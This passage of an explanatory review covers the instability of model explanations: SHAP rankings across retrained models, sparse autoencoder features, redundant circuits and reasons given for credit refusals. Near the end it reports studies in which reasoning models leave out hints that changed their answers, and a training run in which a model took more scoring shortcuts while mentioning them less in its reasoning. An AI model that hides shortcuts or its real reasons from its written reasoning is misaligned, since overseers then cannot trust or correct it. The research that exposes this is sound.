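Neural networks clearly met the premise on the tumour data. Among 20 retrained networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of features (87%) had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 162 pairs (37%) for XGBoost. To check whether sampling noise in SHAP was responsible, the researchers explained a single network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11% of pairs exceeded the 10% threshold with 50 background cases, and 4% with 200. But the paper's main comparisons also used a new split of the data for each seed. When the researchers gave all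 the XGBoost models the same training and test data, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%, so part of the networks' 87% may also come from changes in the data.

### Why boosted trees exaggerate the difference

Gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time, and each new tree learns to predict the errors that remain. Suppose the first tree splits on x₁, which is correlated with x₂. That tree captures much of the signal the two features share, so x₂ has less to add in later trees and credit concentrates on x₁. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calls this effect first-mover bias.

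*The Attribution Impossibility* estimates the size of this effect with an idealised model. Once x₁ is known, only a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of x₂ is new. If the two features win splits in proportion to 1 and 1 − ρ², and attributions are proportional to the number of splits, then

$$\frac{\varphi_1}{\varphi_2} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the trees split on x₁ 84 times out of 100 and on x₂ 16 times, a ratio of about 5.3. This calculation uses the full signal of x₁ in every round, although earlier trees have already used part of it.

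Real trees show a much smaller gap, so the paper adds a correction:

$$\frac{\varphi_1}{\varphi_2} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha\rho^2}$$

Here α is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures. A tree with a single split can only divide a feature into high and low values. If the feature's values follow a bell curve, this split captures at most 2/π, or about 64%, of their variance. With α = 2/π, the corrected ratio at a correlation of 0.9 is about 2.1. The table compares the two formulas with the ratios of splits that the researchers measured in artificial data.

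| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Corrected, α = 2/π | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 2.06 | 2.35 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

The correction works reasonably well for trees with one split. At depth 3, correlation hardly affects the ratio, and at depth 6 the ratio is already 1.65 when the correlation is 0.3, so most of that gap must have another cause. Attributions are also only roughly proportional to splits, especially in deeper trees.

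Adding trees to a boosted model makes the bias worse. Caraker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with five equally important features and a correlation of 0.9. Credit became steadily more concentrated as they added trees to a single model, but not when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions. A single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible explanations of any method they tested, though the difference was modest on these data (a stability score of 0.938, against 0.958 for an ordinary boosted model). Training each tree on only a random subset of the features weakens the bias but does not remove it.

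The exaggeration depends on the training method. In a random forest, the trees train independently, so interchangeable features get nearly equal credit as the number of trees grows. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one of several overlapping features and drop the rest, so even a model that is easy to read can split the credit 100/0.

### How often rankings change in public datasets

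*The Attribution Impossibility* also surveys 77 public datasets. For each one, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds, letting each tree use a random 80% of the cases and features. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the pair against the majority. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

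The survey counted a dataset as unstable even if the only reversal was between two unimportant features. It didn't measure whether the most important feature changed, although the paper's introduction describes the unstable datasets that way. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could cross the threshold, which helps explain why 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

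The researchers call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. They put the chance of detecting one at 60% in one passage and 32% in another. The 32% figure is correct for a pair with a true flip rate of exactly 10%, if three models have to disagree. But chance can also make a stable pair look unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable. If 20 such pairs vary independently, the chance that at least one looks unstable is about 79%. So the true share of unstable datasets could be higher or lower than 68%. The measured share also varied between 50% and 75% when the researchers tried other tree settings on eight of the datasets.

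### Do dominant features keep their rank?

Clearly dominant features usually keep their rank better than middling ones, although most of the evidence comes from tree-based models. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 79 features from 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September ranked second in 93. One middling feature, recording whether a customer had used revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st.

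The lowest-ranked feature came last in all 100 models, but the trees could hardly use it because it marked an eight-month payment delay in April, which applied to only two accounts. The source of the variation is also unclear. Lin and Wang mention only different seeds and default settings, but XGBoost ignores the seed under those settings, so the seeds probably also changed the split between training and test data.

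Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their neural network for intensive-care patients when they changed only SHAP's background sample. They divided each ranking into quarters and measured the overlap between matching quarters by dividing the number of features in both by the number in either. With 100 background patients, the average overlap was 0.90 for the top quarter, 0.79 and 0.83 for the middle two, and 0.95 for the bottom one. Part of this pattern results from dividing the ranking into quarters, because a feature can leave the top quarter only by falling, while one in the middle can leave in either direction.

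Even the most important features may be less consistent across retrained networks. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) retrained several models 20 times to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. On the same measure, the average overlap between top-five lists was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest, but only 0.38 for the baseline neural network. Two lists that share three of five features have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43, so the network's lists typically shared two or three. Features with almost no importance in the tree models often changed rank, which qualifies the finding that the least important features are stable.

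A feature with a large attribution can still have an unstable rank if a near-copy has almost the same attribution. In the tumour data, the perimeter and area measurements had average attributions of 0.94 and 0.90, and they swapped ranks in almost half of the comparisons.

### Informative features and features that stand out

Attributions may also reflect how visible a feature is more than how well it predicts the outcome. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats. In the second, half of each group had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested each network on all three.

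The table gives the probability that a network scored a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally common | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks performed much worse when the watermark stopped being a clue, so they had learned to use it. If attributions reflect the information a network uses, they should give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

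Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. They used integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. The ratio was about 2 in all three groups of networks when the test picture had a watermark, and about 1 when it didn't. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training or equally common on cats and dogs explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

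The researchers then reversed the coding of the pictures, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same, and new networks trained on them classified them about as well. Yet the gradient-based version of SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three groups, which is unsurprising because, with a baseline of zero, they tend to give larger attributions to pixels with higher numbers.

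The attributions may still have described the networks accurately, because a feature that is uninformative about the outcome on its own can still be useful to a model. For example, to find the weight of flour in a bowl, we subtract the weight of the bowl from the total. If people choose their bowls at random, we can't learn anything about the flour from the bowl's weight alone, but we still need it for the calculation. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A network trained with watermarks on half of the pictures may likewise use the watermark to work out what lies beneath it. Even the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark affected their outputs.

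The analysis also discarded the sign of each attribution, which might have shown that the first group of networks treated the watermark as evidence for a dog. The maps people look at often omit the sign too, and someone who saw a bright watermark on one could not tell whether the network had learned to use it as a clue. But salience doesn't always hide what a network has learned. In the two-object pictures of *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

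## Is a network's internal structure, or its own account, a more consistent explanation?

An attribution can show that a watermark affected a network's output, but not whether the network used it as evidence of a dog or only had to filter it out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the steps between input and output. They look for internal features, which are patterns that a network represents in its activations (the numbers its units pass on), and for circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour.

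Explanations based on a network's internal structure can disagree with each other, as attributions do. Although a trained network has only one set of weights, researchers who search it twice often find different features and circuits.

### Why one neuron serves several features

Many neurons (single units) in language models respond to several unrelated things. This complicates the simplest approach to explaining a network, which is to work out what each neuron responds to. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

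Suppose one layer of a bank's network has only two neurons but represents three internal features. Each feature adds its own pair of numbers to the neurons' activations.

| Internal feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 |
| High debt | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent move | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. To measure a feature, a later layer can multiply the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and add the results. If an applicant has only missed payments, the activations are (1, 0) and the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then changes the negative values to zero, giving 1, 0 and 0, which correctly shows that only missed payments are present.

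If the applicant also has high debt, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and missed payments and debt both measure 0.5 instead of 1. So superposition works well only when few features are present at once. Large networks have more room, because a space with hundreds of dimensions can hold many directions that are nearly at right angles and so hardly interfere with one another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

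### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites the activations at one place in the original network as a sum of a few internal features chosen from a long list, called a dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

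Here $h$ is the list of activations and $z$ says how strongly each feature in the dictionary is present. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, detects the features, and the decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, holds the direction that each feature adds to the activations, like the rows of the bank's table. The result, $\hat h$, should be close to $h$, so training minimises

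$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, usually the sum of their strengths, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight. Making every strength tiny and every direction long could avoid this penalty, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

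After training, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate each feature and describes what they have in common. No one specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should learn, and its training starts from random weights, so its dictionary can depend on the random seed.

### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets the starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B (a language model with 8 billion parameters), shared only 30% of their features. Two with 32,768 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

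Because the language model was identical each time, the variation is closer to the sampling noise in SHAP than to retraining instability. One difference from SHAP is that training an autoencoder for longer reduces the variation but doesn't remove it.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia with different random seeds. On average, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest match in another autoencoder responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder would not have found the feature for court citations.

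Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses. They attribute the variation between dictionaries to the loss function, which is not convex, so training can settle on many different solutions.

### How to count a shared feature

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to match them before they can compare two dictionaries. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three different measures for the same comparison:

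- the average similarity between each feature and its closest counterpart
- the share of features whose closest counterpart has a similarity above 0.7
- the share that also pass this test for the encoder, with the encoder and decoder agreeing on which features belong together

The same two dictionaries can get different consistency scores depending on the measure. Suppose one dictionary has three features, whose decoder similarities to their closest counterparts in the other are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40. The average similarity is 0.70, and two of the three features (67%) pass a threshold of 0.7. If the encoder pairs the middle feature with a different counterpart, only one feature (33%) passes the strictest test, which also requires the encoder and decoder to agree on the counterpart.

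Paulo and Belrose used the strictest test. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, instead averaged similarity across features and reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders trained on a language model. They present this as evidence against the pessimism of earlier work. But the average doesn't show what fraction of the features are shared. With a threshold of 0.7, all the features pass if each has a similarity of 0.80, but only 60% pass if 60% have a similarity of 1 and the rest have 0.5, which gives the same average.

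Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature in one autoencoder had a match, meaning a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other 95.

| Study | Language model | Dictionary size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share passing the encoder and decoder tests | 30% |
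| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Share passing the encoder and decoder tests | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance of reappearing, decoder only | 75% |

Both studies got nearly the same matches whether each feature needed its own counterpart or several could share one. The encoder test probably matters more than this rule, but the studies also used different models, layers, dictionary sizes and amounts of training, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 42% and 75% comes from how they measured matches.

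When Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary for the same model, the share of common features fell. This is a problem for the largest language models, which presumably need the largest dictionaries.

### Which kind of autoencoder is steadier?

Song and colleagues recommend TopK autoencoders and support this with a theorem. It states that two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features, under these conditions:

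1. Each dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly, using at most $k$ features at a time.
2. No two different combinations of up to $k$ features from one dictionary produce the same activations.
3. The data cover enough combinations of features.

The bank's three features show why the second condition matters. If only one feature is active at a time, every set of activations has a single explanation. If two can be active at once, missed payments and high debt together give (0.5, 0.87), the same activations as a recent move with a strength of −1. Autoencoders usually rule out negative strengths, but the theorem's condition allows them.

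In a test with 16 artificial features, the average similarity to the true features was 0.97 for TopK autoencoders and 0.63 for standard ones, which use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. The TopK autoencoders had an advantage because the researchers set them to use exactly as many features as were active in each example. Real autoencoders are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. They don't reconstruct activations exactly, and the theorem requires $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples to guarantee the result, where $F$ is the size of the dictionary and $k$ is the number of active features. For the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, with $F$ = 16,384 and $k$ = 64, this is more than 10³⁶⁰. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

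The two other teams found that standard autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones on real language models. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for one layer of GPT-2. Stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable ones in at most 5%. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature.

| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation reproduced | Unstable features | Stable features |
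|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Standard | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most stable autoencoders reproduced the activations least accurately. Even at nearly equal accuracy, the standard autoencoder with 91 active features was more stable than the TopK one with 32. But it used almost three times as many features to describe each word, which makes its explanations longer and harder to read.

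### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the variation is less serious than it looks, because the stable features contribute most to GPT-2's predictions. They deleted features from the autoencoder's reconstruction, passed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. Unstable features are active less often, so they deleted four of them for every stable one. Even so, deleting stable features made the predictions far worse than deleting unstable ones.

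The unstable features also tended to be simpler. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. But a feature with a small average effect can still be important. For example, a feature that detects a rare kind of fraud would hardly affect a model's average accuracy, but an auditor might want to find it.

A second argument is that autoencoders trained from different seeds often represent the same information with different directions. Suppose a network stores a customer's location as a point on a map. One autoencoder might represent it with three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, starting from east, and another with three directions spaced the same way, starting from west. Both can represent every location exactly as a mix of two directions. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a similarity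 of only 0.5, so by the usual test the autoencoders share no features, even though they represent the same map.

The unstable features of GPT-2 partly fit this explanation. Directions computed from one autoencoder's unstable features also described those of other autoencoders well, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one autoencoder did almost as well on the others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces covered by features are alike even across different language models.

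However, the shared region is large. The unstable features spread over roughly 60% as many dimensions as the activations do, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The researchers also showed in artificial data that features confined to a small region become unstable in this way, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause. Even if it did, a user who wants a list of named reasons would still get a different list from each autoencoder.

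Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the features reappeared across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature means anything, just as a sensible-looking saliency map is weak evidence that the map reflects the network. Reappearing across seeds is a better test, although a feature can also reappear because every autoencoder makes the same mistake.

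### Circuits in tiny networks

A list of internal features doesn't explain how a network uses them, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of parts that still produces the behaviour when the rest of the network is disrupted. They typically find one by switching off other parts or replacing those parts' activations with values from another input. They then try to work out what each part of the circuit computes.

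*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this procedure leads to a single answer. It used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. An interpretation of a circuit assigns a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every unit, and each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations.

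An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a bank has two credit reports on each applicant, and a network flags applicants if exactly one of the reports lists a default. If $s$ is the number of reports that list one, the network computes

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.5), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - s), \qquad \text{output} = 3 - 2(p + q)$$

| Reports listing a default | p | q | Output |
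|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

One analyst counts any value above 0 as "yes". Unit p then means "at least one report lists a default", q means "not both do", and the network flags applicants for whom both statements are true. Another analyst counts only values above 1 as "yes". For this analyst, p means "both reports list a default", q means "neither does", and the network flags applicants for whom both statements are false. Both analysts get the right output for every applicant, but they disagree about what p and q represent.

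This example is ambiguous because the analysts describe graded numbers in yes/no terms. A third analyst could say that p and q both depend on the number of defaults, which would be more accurate than either account. Méloux and colleagues considered only logical operations, so some of their interpretations may conflict for the same reason. But this can't explain why there were 85 circuits, since they counted those before interpreting any units.

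Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

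### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using the standard task of completing sentences such as "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul gave the keys to" with the correct name. Their search penalised any connection that an earlier circuit already used.

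Chen and colleagues found two circuits that always scored the correct name above the incorrect one, even with the rest of the network switched off. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, each less than 4% of the total, and they shared only 96. The researchers call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. They also found a working circuit with just three connections. None of those connections was essential, because their search could find other good circuits without it.

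Earlier studies found backup parts in language models, which take over when researchers switch off the parts that normally do a job. Chen and colleagues argue that their two circuits are different, because both play a role in the intact network. When they switched off only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46% even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained, so the second circuit is not simply a backup.

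A circuit that works with the rest of the network switched off may not be one the model normally relies on. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections in this analysis, and a search through that many may assemble a working circuit that the full network doesn't use. Switching off the rest of the network also produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, a weakness shared by deletion tests on images.

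### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied a smaller question that can be answered completely. It started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. This shows that the group of neurons affected the answer, but not whether all 18 were necessary.

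Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer (here, Simba), while replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

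| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where non-overlapping subsets each changed it | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model gave the correct answer only a small lead over the intermediate one. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small lead, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

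Additive effects could explain why separate subsets of neurons can each change the answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the correct answer's lead by 1 point. If the lead is 4.5 points, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 7.5 points, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, so the separate subsets may be parts of one mechanism that sums many small effects, rather than different mechanisms.

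The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check the text the models would have written.

Another experiment in the study shows that conclusions about circuits, like those about the radar images, depend on the baseline, meaning the values that replace the removed part. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%. Replacing them with their values from other questions about capitals made almost no difference, because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model relied on their signal, but the experiment gave no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city.

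### Are several valid circuits a defect?

A network may have several working circuits simply because it is redundant, just as any 10 of the bank's 20 warning signs were enough for a refusal. Presenting one circuit as the only one would be a mistake.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control a model. But redundancy can matter a great deal for control, because an engineer who disables one circuit to stop a harmful behaviour needs to know whether another can still produce it. The engineer can test this by running the model without the circuit.

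Redundancy can't make two contradictory accounts of the same part both true. Analysts who read unit p as "at least one" and those who read it as "both" can't all be right about what it represents. The problem is their test, which accepts any account that gives the right outputs. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because several can be equally simple. They propose stricter tests that also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

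So studying internal structure still leaves the problem of multiple explanations. Besides the many models that fit the same data, known as the Rashomon set, these studies found many accounts that fit a single model. Barez and colleagues recommend describing an autoencoder's features as one valid approximation, and Chen and colleagues make a similar point about circuits. Some engineers instead build language models whose internal features are easier to interpret from the start.

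### A model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text reads like an explanation, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, but the results show that fluent reasoning can leave out a factor that changed the answer.

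Training can make such omissions more common if it acts directly on the written reasoning as well as on the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives the results of one such run, where a shortcut means a way to score well without doing the task as intended:

- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
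- Words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less in the first run. That run was small and did not produce a released model, but anyone monitoring only its written reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

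## What do inconsistent explanations mean for credit decisions and the law?

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the law often requires it to give reasons. If the bank uses a neural network, those reasons may depend on choices that have nothing to do with the applicant, such as the random seed. Two studies of lending data have measured how much such choices change the reasons.

### A Bank of England study of credit-card customers

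Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict which of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers would default. The Bank of England published the study, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, as a staff working paper, which does not represent its policy. The networks all learned from the same 80% of the records and differed only in the seed and four settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of each training step, the number of hidden units and the rule for updating the weights. The values listed in the paper make 144 combinations.

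The researchers computed attributions with DeepLift SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for networks, and compared networks that were more than 78% accurate. The customer's most recent repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of them and the least important in another 34%. Sex was the most important feature in 9% of the networks according to one passage of the paper and 12% according to another. Logistic regression was about as accurate, and its explanations stayed almost the same.

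These figures may overstate how much good models disagree, because 78% is a low accuracy cutoff. Because 77.88% of all the customers did not default, a network that predicted "no default" for everyone would be right about 78% of the time. On a random test set of 6,000 customers, it would have roughly a 40% chance of reaching the cutoff. We have no good reason to expect repayment status to rank first for a network that has learned so little.

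The paper ranks features by "effect size" without stating whether this ignores the sign. If the sign counts, a feature with a large negative average would come last even in a network that relied on it heavily. That could explain why the same feature was so often both first and last.

The comparison with logistic regression was also uneven. The researchers compared the networks' SHAP values with the regression's coefficients, and they varied only the regression's solver and its penalty on large weights. Logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights, which every solver approaches, so its coefficients should be stable.

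Kumar and colleagues conclude that the networks made similar predictions but had different explanations. After allowing for differences in settings, the average similarity was 73.9 out of 100 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations. But each of these scores has its own scale:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{d_{\max} - d}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

Here $d$ is the average absolute difference between two networks' predictions or attributions. The most similar pair always scores 100 and the least similar pair 0. If pairs differ by 0 to 0.10 in their predictions and by 0 to 0.02 in their attributions, a prediction difference of 0.026 scores 74, while a smaller attribution difference of 0.0094 scores only 53. A single unusual network can also widen one of these ranges and raise the scores of all the other pairs. The figures of 73.9 and 52.8 therefore don't show that the predictions were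 more alike than the explanations.

On the same scales, changing the seed lowered the similarity of predictions by 8.3 points and the similarity of explanations by 3.9 points. These two figures are just as hard to compare, but they don't support the idea that the seed mainly affects explanations.

The XGBoost models that Lin and Wang trained on Taiwanese credit-card records nearly always ranked the same feature first, so the instability doesn't come from the data alone.

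### How often would an applicant's reasons change?

*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) measured how often people would get different reasons if a company switched to an equally good model. It used the Taiwanese data, Give Me Some Credit and a set of car-insurance records.

For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, a mix of logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, and kept the best 36. They also trained the best design 100 times with different seeds. They judged each model by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. A model that gives everyone the same risk score gets only 50% on this measure, so it would not count as a good model.

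They then used SHAP to explain the scores of 1,000 people. They used the same background cases and random samples for every model, so sampling noise can't account for the differences.

| Dataset | Models compared | Top three reasons differ | A top-five reason reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 100 seeds | 51.1% | 9.3% |
| | Best 36 models | 79.4% | 54.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100 seeds | 35.6% | 10.4% |
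| | Best 36 models | 59.9% | 29.0% |
| Car insurance | 100 seeds | 43.4% | 0.6% |
| | Best 36 models | 76.6% | 23.6% |

Two explanations have different top three reasons if the features or their signs differ, regardless of order. A reason reverses if it raises the person's risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other. For one customer, an earlier month's repayment status was among the top five reasons under some models and had the opposite effect under others.

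These figures are for a baseline of 100 random cases. When the baseline was the average applicant instead, the top three reasons differed more often in all six comparisons, and in up to 83.5% of cases.

The first measure is strict, because changing one of the three reasons counts as a different explanation. The figures also include people the lender would accept, and pairs of models that would make different decisions. But with a cutoff that accepts half of the applicants, two equivalent models disagreed about only 4% to 13% of applicants. Most changes in the reasons therefore happened without a change in the decision.

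A lender can't reliably identify the affected applicants by checking how much their scores vary between models. On two of the three datasets, this variation had almost no correlation with how consistent the explanations were. On the third, Give Me Some Credit, explanations tended to be less consistent when scores varied more, but the link was weak to moderate.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

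In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, these reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

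The commentary does not require one method for selecting the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant, one factor at a time, with all applicants or with those who narrowly passed. These two baselines can produce different reasons even for a linear model. For example, under the earlier formula, score = 500 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments, with a pass mark of 550, an applicant who earns 40 and has missed three payments is refused.

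| Comparison group | Average income | Average missed payments | Attribution of income | Attribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 1 | −20 | −80 |
| Applicants who narrowly passed | 70 | 2 | −60 | −40 |

The main reason is missed payments with the first group and income with the second. A notice that lists four reasons would include both. But when a model has dozens of features, the choice of group can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

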